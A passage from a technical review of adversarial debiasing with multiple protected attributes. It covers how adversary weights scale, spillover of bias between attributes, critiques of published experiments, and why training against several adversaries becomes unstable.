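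For a numerical attribute such as age, the lowest possible squared error is Var(A) minus the variance that Z explains, so it depends on the units of A. Dividing ages by 60 divides their variance by 3,600, from 166 to 0.046. The same λ then gives the age term 3,600 times less weight than it would with age in years.

Converting the age penalty to nats allows a fairer comparison with sex. If age and its prediction from Z follow a joint normal distribution, and Z explains a small share R² of the variance in age, the mutual information is about R²/2. The squared-error penalty is λ·Var(A)·R², or about λ·2Var(A) per nat. An age weight of 400 is then equivalent to about 37 on the cross-entropy scale if ages use the 60-year scale, and about 4 if they use the 120-year scale. Rescaling ages to a variance of 1 would remove this arbitrary scale factor.

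Squared error also misses some leakage. If Z reveals that a person is either very young or very old, but the average age in that group is the same as everyone else's, the adversary's best guess under squared error is still the overall average, so the penalty is zero. An adversary trained with cross-entropy to predict age bands would detect the pattern.

More classes raise the maximum penalty, which is ln K for K equal groups. However, an attribute with many classes is often hard to predict, so the penalty may stay well below that maximum. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested attackers on a film recommender without debiasing. The attackers reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for gender, compared with 50% for guessing. For occupation, which had 21 categories, they reached 11%, compared with about 5% for guessing. Even for gender, the leakage may be far below the maximum. With two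 equal groups, an attacker who is right 71% of the time in each extracts only about 0.09 of the available 0.693 nats.

An attribute's correlation with the task affects how much information about it is removed, even when all the losses use the same units. At equal weights, training removes information about each attribute until removing one more nat would raise the task loss by the same amount for every attribute. Information about an attribute with little relevance to the task may disappear almost completely before reaching that point, while an attribute that is useful for the task remains easy to recover. This is a sensible way to minimise the total number of nats leaked, but it protects some attributes much better than others.

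The balance also depends on the scale of the task loss, L_Y. Dividing L_Y by 100 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying every λ_k by 100, because only the relative weights of the losses matter. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, make this dependence on relative weights explicit by requiring the weights on the task, an adversary and a fairness penalty to add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers at least one of the others.

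### A grid of 36 weight pairs

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) varied two adversary weights together. Their model, AdvXMultVAE, extends the recommender of Ganhör and colleagues from one adversary to several. An encoder compresses a user's history of films or songs into a vector, and a decoder uses the vector to reconstruct the history and rank new items. One adversary predicts gender from the vector with a cross-entropy loss, and another predicts age with a squared-error loss. The weights apply only to the reversed gradients.

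The film dataset, MovieLens-1M, has 6,040 users (28% women) and 3,416 films. The music dataset, a subset of LFM-2b, has 8,663 users (19% women) and 47,383 tracks. Escobedo and colleagues weighted the gender loss to compensate for the imbalance, and scaled ages to a range of 60 years for films and 120 for music. They set each adversary's weight to 0, 1, 200, 400, 600 or 800, using such large values because the recommender's own loss is much larger than the adversaries' losses. They ran each of the 36 pairs of weights five times, on different splits of the users.

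After each run, the researchers froze the recommender and trained new attackers. The table shows the setting that best hid gender and the setting that best hid age, for one adversary and for two. NDCG measures ranking quality and is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the recommender's list. Age error is the attacker's average error as a percentage of the age range, so a higher number means better protection. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five folds.

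| Data and adversaries | Chosen for | Ranking quality | Attacker's balanced accuracy for gender | Attacker's age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, none | – | 62.7 ± 1.0 | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 14.5 ± 0.4 |
| Films, gender only | Gender | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 59.1 ± 5.6 | 14.5 ± 0.5 |
| Films, both | Gender | 61.2 ± 1.1 | 57.1 ± 5.7 | 16.9 ± 0.4 |
| Films, age only | Age | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 69.3 ± 1.6 | 17.1 ± 0.4 |
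| Films, both | Age | 61.1 ± 1.2 | 59.0 ± 3.8 | 17.1 ± 0.4 |
| Music, none | – | 47.5 ± 0.2 | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 4.28 ± 0.16 |
| Music, gender only | Gender | 46.5 ± 0.2 | 53.0 ± 2.5 | 4.32 ± 0.18 |
| Music, both | Gender | 45.9 ± 0.3 | 52.8 ± 1.8 | 4.33 ± 0.16 |
| Music, age only | Age | 47.4 ± 0.3 | 68.0 ± 1.4 | 4.37 ± 0.13 |
| Music, both | Age | 46.8 ± 0.3 | 53.4 ± 1.6 | 4.40 ± 0.16 |

On the film data, training with both adversaries hid both attributes and lowered ranking quality about as much as hiding gender alone did. The attacker's accuracy for gender fell from 70% to 57%, and its error for age rose from 14.5% to about 17% of the range. Both changes are well outside the spread across folds. If Escobedo and colleagues divided ages by 60, the age error rose from 8.7 to 10.3 years. Always guessing the average age would give roughly the same error if the ages, which have a standard deviation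 of 12.9 years, are normally distributed. Little information about age may therefore have been left to remove.

The apparent advantage of two adversaries over one for hiding gender is much weaker. The differences of 2 points on films and 0.2 points on music lie within the spread. The comparison also favours the pair, because 25 settings used both adversaries and only five used the gender adversary alone. The best of 25 noisy results tends to look better than the best of five.

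The rise in age error on music is also within the spread, from 4.28% to 4.40% of the range, or from about 5.1 to 5.3 years. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that musical taste has a weaker link to the ages people declare on the platform. Another possible cause is the loss scale, since by the conversion above even the largest age weight, 800, equals only about 8 on the cross-entropy scale. A run with standardised ages could separate the two explanations. The loss in ranking quality on music, however, is clearly larger than the spread, including the extra 0.6 points lost with the second adversary in the settings chosen for gender.

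Escobedo and colleagues plotted results for the whole grid of weights on the film data. Ranking quality fell as the weights rose. The attacker's accuracy for gender dropped sharply once the gender weight reached 200, was lowest when both weights were 400, and rose again from a gender weight of 600. The attacker's error for age rose at an age weight of 200, levelled off from 400, and was best when both weights were 600. The gender weight had little effect on age. A gender weight of 1 had no useful effect, and the grid has no values between 1 and 200, so it doesn't show where removal begins.

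The renewed rise in gender leakage cannot happen at the true optimum. Suppose Z minimises the objective at λ and Z′ minimises it at a higher weight λ′, with all other weights fixed. Z is at least as good as Z′ at the lower weight, and Z′ is at least as good as Z at the higher one. Adding these two inequalities gives

(λ′ − λ)(I(Z′;A) − I(Z;A)) ≤ 0,

so a higher weight on an attribute can never increase its leakage. Either training at 600 and above stopped short of the optimum, or the rise is noise, which is possible with a spread of almost 6 points. Escobedo and colleagues favour the first explanation and suspect that large weights steer the encoder's updates too far towards the adversaries' objectives.

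### How well a weight transfers to another model

Yu and colleagues reran AdvXMultVAE as a baseline for their own method and added its adversaries to two other recommenders, NCF and LightGCN. They used a gradient scale of 600 and treated age as three categories. The results on MovieLens-1M with gender and age adversaries differed greatly between recommenders.

| Recommender | Ranking quality, before | Ranking quality, after | Attackers' accuracy, before | Attackers' accuracy, after |
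|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 4.1 | 4.1 | 71.9% | 46.7% |
| LightGCN | 4.6 | 2.3 | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| MultVAE | 4.4 | 2.1 | 68.1% | 41.0% |

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy averaged over the two attributes, for which guessing gives about 42%. The same scale removed much of the information from NCF without lowering ranking quality. It halved ranking quality on both MultVAE and LightGCN, but removed nearly all the information from MultVAE and little from LightGCN. Yu and colleagues selected settings for the strongest removal, so a smaller weight might have given a better compromise. The attackers' accuracy varied between runs by 7 points for NCF and 10 for MultVAE, but the differences in ranking quality are far too large for that kind of noise to explain. They suggest that developers need to choose the weights again for each architecture.

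Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, give a recommender one adversary weight for users and another for items, rather than weights for two attributes of the same person. They acknowledge that varying the weight in this kind of weighted sum may not recover the whole Pareto front. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) varies a single adversarial strength and tests how well a linear classifier recovers sex, tissue, measuring platform and data series from the representation. The representation still contained some information about these attributes.

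### The claim that the weight hardly matters

Raff and Sylvester report the opposite. They write that any λ from 50 to 2,000 would perform equivalently, and they used 100 throughout without tuning it. Their plot for the Adult data covers weights from 1 to 2,000 and is stable from about 10, while their plot for a health dataset is flat across its whole range.

Their results on Adult suggest why. The debiased classifier had an accuracy of 0.7543, a discrimination of 0.0000 and a consistency of 1.0000. Discrimination is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. Consistency is 1 minus the average difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction for similar people. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a discrimination of exactly 0 and a consistency of exactly 1, and its accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right.

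Without records that have missing values, the standard Adult test set contains 15,060 people, of whom 11,360 earn 50,000 dollars or less. Predicting a low income for everyone therefore gives an accuracy of 0.7543, which matches the reported accuracy to four decimal places. Raff and Sylvester took their data splits from earlier work, so their test set may differ, but the model's accuracy, discrimination and consistency together leave little doubt that it predicted the same income for everyone. Their ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.7022, lower than that of this constant prediction, which explains why debiasing appeared to improve accuracy by 5 points. One of their two debiased models for the health data also had a discrimination of 0.0000 and a consistency of 1.0000, and the other was within 0.001 of both.

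Their model selection encouraged this outcome. They kept the model with the lowest discrimination on validation data from 50 epochs of training, and used accuracy only to break ties. A constant model has the lowest possible discrimination, so they would choose it over any useful model with even a slight difference between groups.

A plateau is to be expected at high weights. Once λ is large enough to outweigh the task loss from removing the last trace of the attribute, raising it further doesn't change the optimum. The optimiser has a similar effect. If the task gradient and the adversary's gradient are perpendicular and equally large, the encoder's combined gradient at λ = 50 is already within about 1 degree of the pure reversed gradient. Raising λ to 2,000 mostly makes the combined gradient longer, and Adam largely cancels that change in length.

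Raff and Sylvester's result is therefore good evidence that λ stops mattering after the adversary has overwhelmed the task, but poor evidence that developers can skip tuning. One of their models, which protected race and gender in diabetes data, did not collapse. Its consistency was 0.72, so its predictions still varied between people. They say the plot for the diabetes data looks similar, but they do not show it.

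## How protecting one attribute changes the bias on another

All the adversaries act on the same encoder, so a change that hides one attribute can make another easier or harder to recover. A developer who protects only sex may make the model treat age groups less equally. This side effect is called spillover, and a small example with an exact solution shows how it arises.

### A worked game with two attributes

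In a simple example, a model has two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its task is to predict x1 + x2, and it outputs w1x1 + w2x2. Its mean squared error is (w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)², which is zero at w = (1, 1). Attribute A equals x1, so its vector is u_A = (1, 0). Attribute B equals −0.6x1 + 0.8x2, so its vector is u_B = (−0.6, 0.8). The correlation between A and B is −0.6.

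The adversary for attribute k picks a number v_k to maximise 2v_k(w·u_k) − v_k². The term w·u_k is the covariance between the model's output and the attribute. The best choice is v_k = w·u_k, which earns the adversary (w·u_k)², and this payoff is the leakage in the game. When both adversaries play their best choice, the model minimises

(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)² + λ_A w1² + λ_B (0.8w2 − 0.6w1)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a pair of linear equations for w1 and w2:

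(1 + λ_A + 0.36λ_B) w1 − 0.48λ_B w2 = 1

−0.48λ_B w1 + (1 + 0.64λ_B) w2 = 1

| λ_A, λ_B | w1, w2 | Task loss | Leakage of A | Leakage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4, 0 | 0.20, 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0, 4 | 1.10, 0.87 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.002 |
| 4, 4 | 0.28, 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| 100, 100 | 0.02, 0.03 | 1.91 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

Without adversaries, B hardly leaks because the contributions of x2 (+0.8) and x1 (−0.6) to its covariance with the output nearly cancel. The adversary for A pushes w1 down to 0.2, which shrinks the contribution of x1 to −0.12. This offsets little of the 0.8, so the leakage of B rises more than tenfold, although w2 has not changed. A developer who measured leakage only before debiasing would have concluded that B needed no protection.

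Protecting B alone has a milder side effect. It barely reduces task performance, but w1 rises slightly above 1 because a larger w1 helps cancel the contribution of x2. The leakage of A therefore grows from 1 to 1.20.

Suppose the developer codes each attribute so that its covariance with the output is positive, as it is here for both A and B. A small weight on A's adversary then raises the leakage of B if the attributes are negatively correlated, lowers it if they are positively correlated, and leaves it unchanged if they are uncorrelated. If B were +0.6x1 + 0.8x2 instead, its leakage would start at 1.96 and fall to 0.85 with a weight of 4 on A's adversary and 0 on B's.

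With weights of (4, 4), both attributes leak little, but A leaks twice as much as it did with the same λ_A and no adversary for B. To bring A back to 0.04 while keeping λ_B at 4, the developer would have to raise λ_A to about 6.3, which would increase the task loss to 1.01. Weights tuned separately for each attribute are therefore not the right weights for protecting both together.

As both weights grow, w goes to zero, because in two dimensions no other w is perpendicular to both u_A and u_B. The task loss then approaches 2, the loss of a model that always outputs 0. A third input that was useful for the task and unrelated to either attribute would keep its full weight, so how much task performance remains depends on how much of the useful information lies outside the protected directions.

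Much of the apparent protection at high weights also comes from shrinking the output. These adversaries incur a penalty of v_k², so they gain little from a faint signal, but an attacker trained later could multiply the output back up. The undebiased output explains 50% of the variance in A and 2% in B for such an attacker. At (4, 4) it explains 30% and 12%, so B is easier to recover even though its leakage in the game has fallen. At (100, 100) the figures are still 27% and 14%.

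### Race and gender in the diabetes data

Raff and Sylvester found spillover in both directions when they trained a classifier on diabetes data with race and gender as binary protected attributes. Discrimination in the table is again the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

| Attributes protected | Accuracy | Race discrimination | Gender discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 0.042 | 0.046 |
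| Race | 58.4% | 0.002 | 0.071 |
| Gender | 59.4% | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| Both | 59.8% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Protecting race widened the gender difference by about half, and protecting gender nearly doubled the race difference. Protecting both attributes almost eliminated both differences and reduced accuracy no more than protecting either one alone. According to Raff and Sylvester, a model that loses one source of predictive information relies more on other features to compensate, including those tied to the other attribute. Spillover can also occur without this substitution, as in the worked game, when protection removes a contribution that was cancelling another.

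A second version of their method first learns a general-purpose representation and then fits a logistic regression to it. In this version, protecting gender more than doubled the race difference, from 0.041 to 0.098, but protecting race slightly reduced the gender difference, from 0.028 to 0.020. Spillover appeared in three of the four models that protected a single attribute.

Raff and Sylvester kept the model with the lowest discrimination, which probably exaggerates the contrast. When they protected both attributes, they selected the model by its average discrimination over the two, but they did not screen the single-attribute models for discrimination on the other attribute. They also report one result per setting without a measure of spread, so the small differences in accuracy between the three debiased classifiers mean little.

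### Eleven methods on five datasets

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured spillover on a much larger scale. They applied 11 methods to five datasets about income, reoffending, loan default and healthcare use, each with two protected attributes. They protected one attribute and measured outcome disparity on the other, using four types of model and three fairness measures. This gave 120 scenarios for each method, and they ran each scenario 20 times.

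Disparity on the unprotected attribute increased in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method, which generates synthetic records to balance the groups. A method with no effect would produce a small increase about half the time by chance, so the average is less alarming than it seems. Reweighting the training examples, for instance, increased disparity in 49.2% of scenarios, but the increase was both statistically significant and large in only 2.5%.

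When applied to one attribute, the version of adversarial debiasing by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell increased disparity on the other in 64.2% of scenarios. The increase was significant and large in 40.0% of scenarios, compared with an average of 29.1% across all methods.

Chen and colleagues then protected both attributes at once. Averaged over the methods, accuracy fell by 2.4%, compared with 2.1% when they protected one attribute, and the F1 score fell by 1.7%, compared with 0.8%. Accuracy understates the loss in performance because in each of four of the five datasets, between 76% and 83% of people have the same label. A model that gives more people that label loses little accuracy, but it finds fewer people in the smaller class, which lowers F1.

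With two protected attributes, adversarial debiasing left accuracy unchanged and raised the F1 score by 0.3% relative to the original model, but it did little to reduce bias between intersectional groups. It reduced the largest disparity between these groups in only 36.7% of scenarios, compared with 90.0% for reweighting. On average, the largest gap in favourable decisions shrank by 3.7%, while the largest gap in true positive rates grew by 57.5%.

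### How much correlation explains

Chen and colleagues coded the privileged group as 1 for each attribute and expected less spillover when the two attributes were more positively correlated. This expectation matches the sign rule in the worked game. Across their ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they found a rank correlation of −0.64 between the attributes' correlation and the share of harmful scenarios.

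| Dataset | Correlation between its attributes | Scenarios with harm, for each protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −0.069 | 84.1%, 76.5% |
| Mep16 | −0.016 | 48.5%, 51.5% |
| Mep15 | −0.015 | 74.2%, 64.4% |
| Compas | 0.068 | 40.9%, 33.3% |
| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7%, 56.8% |

The evidence for the rule is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The ten combinations come from five datasets, and the two from each dataset share the same correlation. Averaging each pair leaves five points with a rank correlation of −0.5, which is far from significant. Mep15 and Mep16, two healthcare datasets with almost identical correlations, also show very different rates of harm.

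The correlations are also tiny. If A and B in the worked game had a correlation of −0.069 instead of −0.6, a weight of 4 on A would raise the leakage of B by only about 12%. Much of the spillover in these experiments must therefore have other causes, such as the way each method alters the data or the decisions. For example, the worst method balances the data for one attribute, which can unbalance them for the other.

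### Spillover in other models

Reducing bias on one attribute can increase it on another even when the training method doesn't use an adversary. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) tested a penalty on the difference in loss between men and women in a model that reads chest X-rays. On the test set, the average difference in AUROC between the sexes fell from 0.047 to 0.028, but the differences between age groups grew. The paper suggests that similar images lie close together in a network's internal representation, so shifting the decision boundary can change the predictions for a cluster of people of similar age. The test set had only 234 images, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

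In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender stereotypes and tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes. Overall accuracy rose for every attribute. But in the half of the questions where the text gives too little information and the correct answer is "unknown", accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models.

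This fall may have happened because the models became more willing to pick someone, rather than more prejudiced about appearance. When the answer is unknown, choosing either person counts as an error, whether or not the choice follows a stereotype. Accuracy on the questions with enough information rose for every attribute, which is consistent with this explanation.

The amount of spillover depends on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) compared seven methods on sex and race, and for five of them the harm to the attribute left out of training was at most 5%. Two of those five are variants of the paper's own method. The other two methods, which both create synthetic data, had much larger side effects.

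Protecting one attribute can also help with another. *FairEnc* (2026) debiased a glaucoma detection model for every combination of race, gender, ethnicity and language, with identical training settings. Protecting gender and ethnicity together worked better than protecting each alone, but protecting race and language together worked worse. Adding gender or ethnicity to race and language reduced the damage, and the model that protected all four attributes performed well on all of them. A poor result for one pair therefore doesn't prove that a larger set containing it will fail.

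### Two adversaries on CelebA

*Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* (Zhang, Sang and Wang, 2023) reports the worst result for a pair of adversaries. The network predicts the CelebA label Attractive, and the protected attributes are Male and Young. The gaps measure equalised odds, and all figures are percentages. The middle row combines two single-adversary models and gives their average accuracy.

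| Adversaries | Accuracy | Gap for Male | Gap for Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.15 | 26.24 | 20.52 |
| One at a time | 77.62 | 11.56 | 10.48 |
| Both | 64.21 | 48.28 | 7.98 |

With both adversaries, the gap for Young shrank slightly further, but accuracy fell by 13 points and the gap for Male rose to almost twice its level without debiasing. These last two changes moved the model toward a classifier that calls every woman attractive and no man attractive. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of sex and label, that classifier would have an accuracy of 50% and a gap for Male of 100%.

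Zhang, Sang and Wang attribute the loss of accuracy to stronger competition between the task and the two fairness constraints. Competition does not explain why the model became more dependent on sex even though one adversary was trained to remove that dependence. An adversary for Young alone had already reduced the Young gap to 10.48% at an accuracy of 77.71%. Adding the second adversary reduced that gap by another 2.5 points but greatly lowered accuracy.

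Poor weights or failed training are more likely explanations. The paper does not report the adversary weights, any search for them, or the number of runs in the two-attribute experiment. It also uses adversarial debiasing as a baseline for a rival method, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. The rival method reached gaps of 3.73% for Male and 14.57% for Young at 77.84% accuracy.

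The same baseline also failed with a single adversary on UTKFace, another set of face photographs. When the task was to predict sex and the protected attribute was ethnicity, the adversary lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 74.2% and raised the gap from 15.7% to 27.9%. The pattern is much the same as on CelebA, but here there was no second attribute to cause it. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, gives the same UTKFace figures as averages over three runs, so one unlucky run is unlikely to explain them. That version leaves out the two-attribute experiment.

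The CelebA result is therefore good evidence that carelessly adding a second adversary can ruin a model, but weak evidence that Male and Young cannot be protected together. Nicollier and colleagues, who used no adversary, also lost most of their protection for Male at equal weights, but accuracy did not collapse. In Escobedo and colleagues' recommender, removing gender and age together worked almost as well for each attribute as removing it alone.

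### A bound that treats the attributes as independent

A recent theorem seems to rule out this kind of conflict. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, considers an attacker who queries a model to find out which of two populations supplied its training data, for example one of men or one of women. The theorem limits the attacker's advantage, which is 0 if the model's behaviour gives no clue about the population. For several attributes, the limit is

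Adv_k ≤ Δ_k · W_k for every attribute k.

Δ_k is the model's equalised-odds gap for attribute k, defined as the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. W_k ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two populations differ in their mix of attribute k. Naidu describes the bounds as independent and concludes that suppressing leakage about one attribute does not require giving up protection for another.

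The theorem assumes a trained model that meets a limit Δ_k for every attribute at once, and its proof applies the single-attribute argument to each attribute in turn. The proof does not cover how training reached those limits, whether lowering one gap raised another, or how much accuracy was left.

The worked game has the same structure. For any fixed w, the leakage of A depends only on w·u_A and the leakage of B only on w·u_B, so the two formulas are independent in Naidu's sense. But both formulas use the same w, so changing the weights from (0, 0) to (4, 0) divides the leakage of A by 25 and multiplies the leakage of B by more than 11.

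The theorem would also apply to the CelebA model with two adversaries. If one population contained only men and the other only women, W for Male would be 1 and the bound would be at least 0.48, since the larger of the two gaps cannot be below their average. Adding the second adversary would have made the bound for Male much looser, which would not contradict the theorem.

Naidu's conclusion is right in one narrow sense. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has an equalised-odds gap of zero for every attribute, so perfectly protecting one attribute never rules out perfectly protecting the others. But such a model is useless for the task, as is the model in the game when w reaches zero.

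The bound also requires both populations to have the same share of positive labels, which the proof assumes but the theorem does not state. On the Adult test data, a perfect predictor has no equalised-odds gap, so the bound implies that an attacker learns nothing, yet the predictor would still assign the positive label to 30% of men and 11% of women. Naidu discusses a similar effect of unequal shares on accuracy, but not on the prediction rates that the theorem is meant to bound.

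Naidu's experiments enforce equalised odds for one attribute at a time, and the paper leaves enforcement for several attributes to future work. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model can meet all the limits together and still be accurate enough to be useful.

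## Why training against several adversaries becomes unstable, and what steadies it

The adversary weights determine where the equilibrium lies, but training may never reach it, because each encoder step changes the representations the adversaries learn from and each adversary step changes the penalty the encoder is reducing. Zhang and colleagues warn that even with one adversary the method is "hard to get right and often touchy", and that badly chosen hyperparameters make it diverge quickly. Failed training may also explain why the CelebA model with two adversaries became more biased on sex.

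Such failures are hard to spot from the losses. In ordinary training a falling loss means progress, but Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that a game between networks has no single objective to track. An adversary's loss rises whether the encoder removes information or only re-encodes it in a form that this adversary has not yet learned to decode.

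### Rotation around the equilibrium

In the simplest model of the problem, the encoder has one parameter, w, and each adversary has one parameter, v_k. The encoder minimises Σ_k λ_k w v_k and the adversaries maximise it. At w = 0 the representation reveals nothing about the protected attributes. Suppose w and all the v_k start out positive. The encoder reduces w, but the adversaries keep raising v_k while w is above zero, so the push on w is strongest just as w reaches zero. This carries w into negative values, where the attributes are visible again with their signs flipped. The same process then drives w back up through zero.

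If all the players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are

w ← w − η Σ_k λ_k v_k

v_k ← v_k + ηλ_k w.

Let Λ² = Σ_k λ_k², and let u = Σ_k λ_k v_k / Λ be the adversaries' combined push. The updates become w ← w − ηΛu and u ← u + ηΛw. Squaring both and adding them cancels the terms in wu and leaves

w² + u² ← (1 + η²Λ²)(w² + u²).

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²Σ_k λ_k²), which is always greater than 1. With η = 0.1 and every weight equal to 1, 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.6 for one adversary and by 7.1 for four.

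Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, prove that training can be unstable even with a single adversary. They study a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. In their example, updating both networks simultaneously moves the parameters farther from the equilibrium at every learning rate, although infinitely small steps would trace a circle around it. Updating the networks in turn also stops the parameters from moving farther away if the steps are small enough, but they kept cycling without converging. Gradient reversal usually updates the model and its adversary from a single backward pass, so it behaves like simultaneous updating.

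The figure of 7.1 is a worst case, because all four adversaries read the same parameter w. If two adversaries with weight 1 read different directions of the representation, and those directions have correlation ρ, then 1 + |ρ| replaces Σ_k λ_k² in the formula for the fastest growth. Over 100 steps at η = 0.1, the growth factor is 1.6 for uncorrelated directions, 2.2 for a correlation of 0.6 and 2.7 for identical directions. Adding an adversary for an unrelated attribute therefore need not speed up the rotation.

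### How curvature damps the rotation

Balduzzi and colleagues split the second derivatives of any game into a symmetric part, which acts like ordinary gradient descent, and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. The game above has only the antisymmetric part. Real training also has curvature, because the task loss penalises encoders that move away from its optimum and an adversary's loss penalises overconfident predictions.

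If every player's loss has curvature c, each step also shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηc. The distance then changes by a factor of √((1 − ηc)² + η²Λ²), and training converges only if

η < 2c / (c² + Λ²).

With c = 0.1 and η = 0.1, 100 steps against one adversary shrink the distance to 0.61 of its starting value. Against four overlapping adversaries, the distance grows to 2.7 times its starting value in as many steps. A learning rate that works for each adversary alone can therefore fail when they are combined.

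Balduzzi and colleagues show how narrow the margin between convergence and divergence can be. In their two-player test game, each player has a curvature of 1 and the coupling between them is 10, so the formula gives a learning-rate limit of about 0.02. Gradient descent converged extremely slowly at a rate of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1.

One remedy is to add curvature, which Mescheder and colleagues do by penalising the discriminator for the squared gradient of its output with respect to its input. This discourages it from reacting sharply to small changes. They prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small. Their GANs for complex images soon produced only a few kinds of picture without the penalty, but with it they trained a generator for all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

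An adversary that takes Z as input could use the same penalty, but the proof does not carry over directly because it assumes that the generator can match the real data exactly. In debiasing, the task loss usually stops the encoder from fooling the adversaries completely.

Balduzzi and colleagues instead correct the direction of the step. Their symplectic gradient adjustment uses the antisymmetric part of the second derivatives to estimate where the rotation is heading. In the game above, it adds a term proportional to Λ²w that pulls w straight towards zero. It needs about two extra backward passes per step. On a GAN trained to reproduce 16 clusters of points, ordinary training covered only some of the clusters, while adjusted training covered them all. The adjustment moves training towards a stable point and may raise a player's own loss on the way. In debiasing, a stable point doesn't guarantee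 a useful model, since a predictor that gives everyone the same answer can also be stable.

The growth factor also depends on which updates the weights scale. If λ_k scales only the reversed gradient and not the adversary's own update, the growth factor becomes √(1 + η²Σ_k λ_k), with distance suitably rescaled. It then depends on the sum of the weights instead of the sum of their squares. For the two weights of 400 that best hid gender in Escobedo and colleagues' film recommender, the sum is 800 and the sum of squares is 320,000. A weight below 1 is larger than its square, so a weight of 0.1 produces faster rotation when it scales only the reversed gradient than when it scales both updates.

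### Adversaries that learn at different speeds

A slower predictor gives the adversaries time to respond. Suppose λ_k scales only the reversed gradient, the predictor takes steps of size η_P, the adversaries take steps of size η_A, and only the adversaries' losses have curvature, γ. One round of updates multiplies areas in the (w, u) plane by 1 − η_Aγ + η_Pη_AΣ_k λ_k. The path spirals inwards if this is below 1, which requires

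η_P Σ_k λ_k < γ.

As long as η_Aγ is below 2, the limit on the predictor's learning rate doesn't depend on the adversaries' learning rate, η_A. With γ = 0.1 and weights of 1, the predictor's learning rate must stay below 0.1 for one adversary and below 0.025 for four.

With no curvature, the condition can never hold. This agrees with Mescheder and colleagues, who found that separate learning rates did not help in their example. They also show that taking n discriminator steps for each generator step only speeds up the rotation, by a factor of √n. With curvature, extra adversary steps help because each adversary then has a best response to the current encoder and can get close to that response. Balduzzi and colleagues suspect that separate learning rates scale badly with the number of players, but give no evidence. Debiasing may be easier than most cases, since the adversaries affect one another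 only through the encoder, and a single slow encoder may be enough.

Published settings differ on whether the adversaries or the main model should learn faster. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, remove gender or skin tone from face descriptors, the vectors that a face-recognition network computes from photographs. For descriptors from the Arcface network, they train a small encoder for 10,000 steps to recognise people, then train the adversaries for 30,000 steps. After that they alternate 1,200 encoder steps with up to 2,000 adversary steps, with the adversaries' learning rate set to ten times the encoder's. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) give the adversaries a tenth of the main model's learning rate. Neither paper compares different ratios.

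With several attributes, some adversaries learn faster than others. The two-attribute version of PASS trains one adversary per attribute until both reach a target accuracy or 2,000 steps have passed. The adversary for the easier attribute therefore keeps training while the other is still below the target.

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, blame unequal learning speeds for poor privacy in earlier methods. They begin with a warm-up period in which they train the encoder without its adversaries, then train it with them for the same number of epochs.

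The alternative is to raise the weight gradually. Zhang and colleagues set α = √t at step t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The product of the weight and the step size falls as 1/√t, so it eventually drops below any positive γ and satisfies the condition above. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but they used Adam, so it is only a guide.

The schedule is risky when one attribute is harder to predict than the others. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the predictor's step sizes add up to only about 2.3 times its first step size. If an adversary only starts predicting well in that period, the predictor can barely adjust.

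Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering*, use a sigmoid schedule. They want to sort people into clusters without relying on a sensitive attribute, and they multiply the reversed gradient by

2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. The multiplier is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The adversary therefore has only a short head start.

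Their experiments provide little evidence on whether the schedule helps. They protect one attribute at a time and never compare the schedule with a constant multiplier. On two of the three datasets with real attributes, removing the adversary changed their fairness score by 0.001 or less, so any effect of the schedule would have been too small to see.

### Information that moves between subspaces

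An adversary that trains only on the current representation can lose the ability to detect information that an earlier representation revealed. Dhar and colleagues describe how even an ensemble of adversaries for the same attribute could fail for this reason.

1. The encoder stores gender in one part of the descriptor, subspace A, and every adversary learns to read it there.
2. The encoder moves gender to subspace B, where none of the adversaries detects it.
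3. All the adversaries retrain on B and lose their ability to read A.
4. The encoder moves gender back to A without any penalty.

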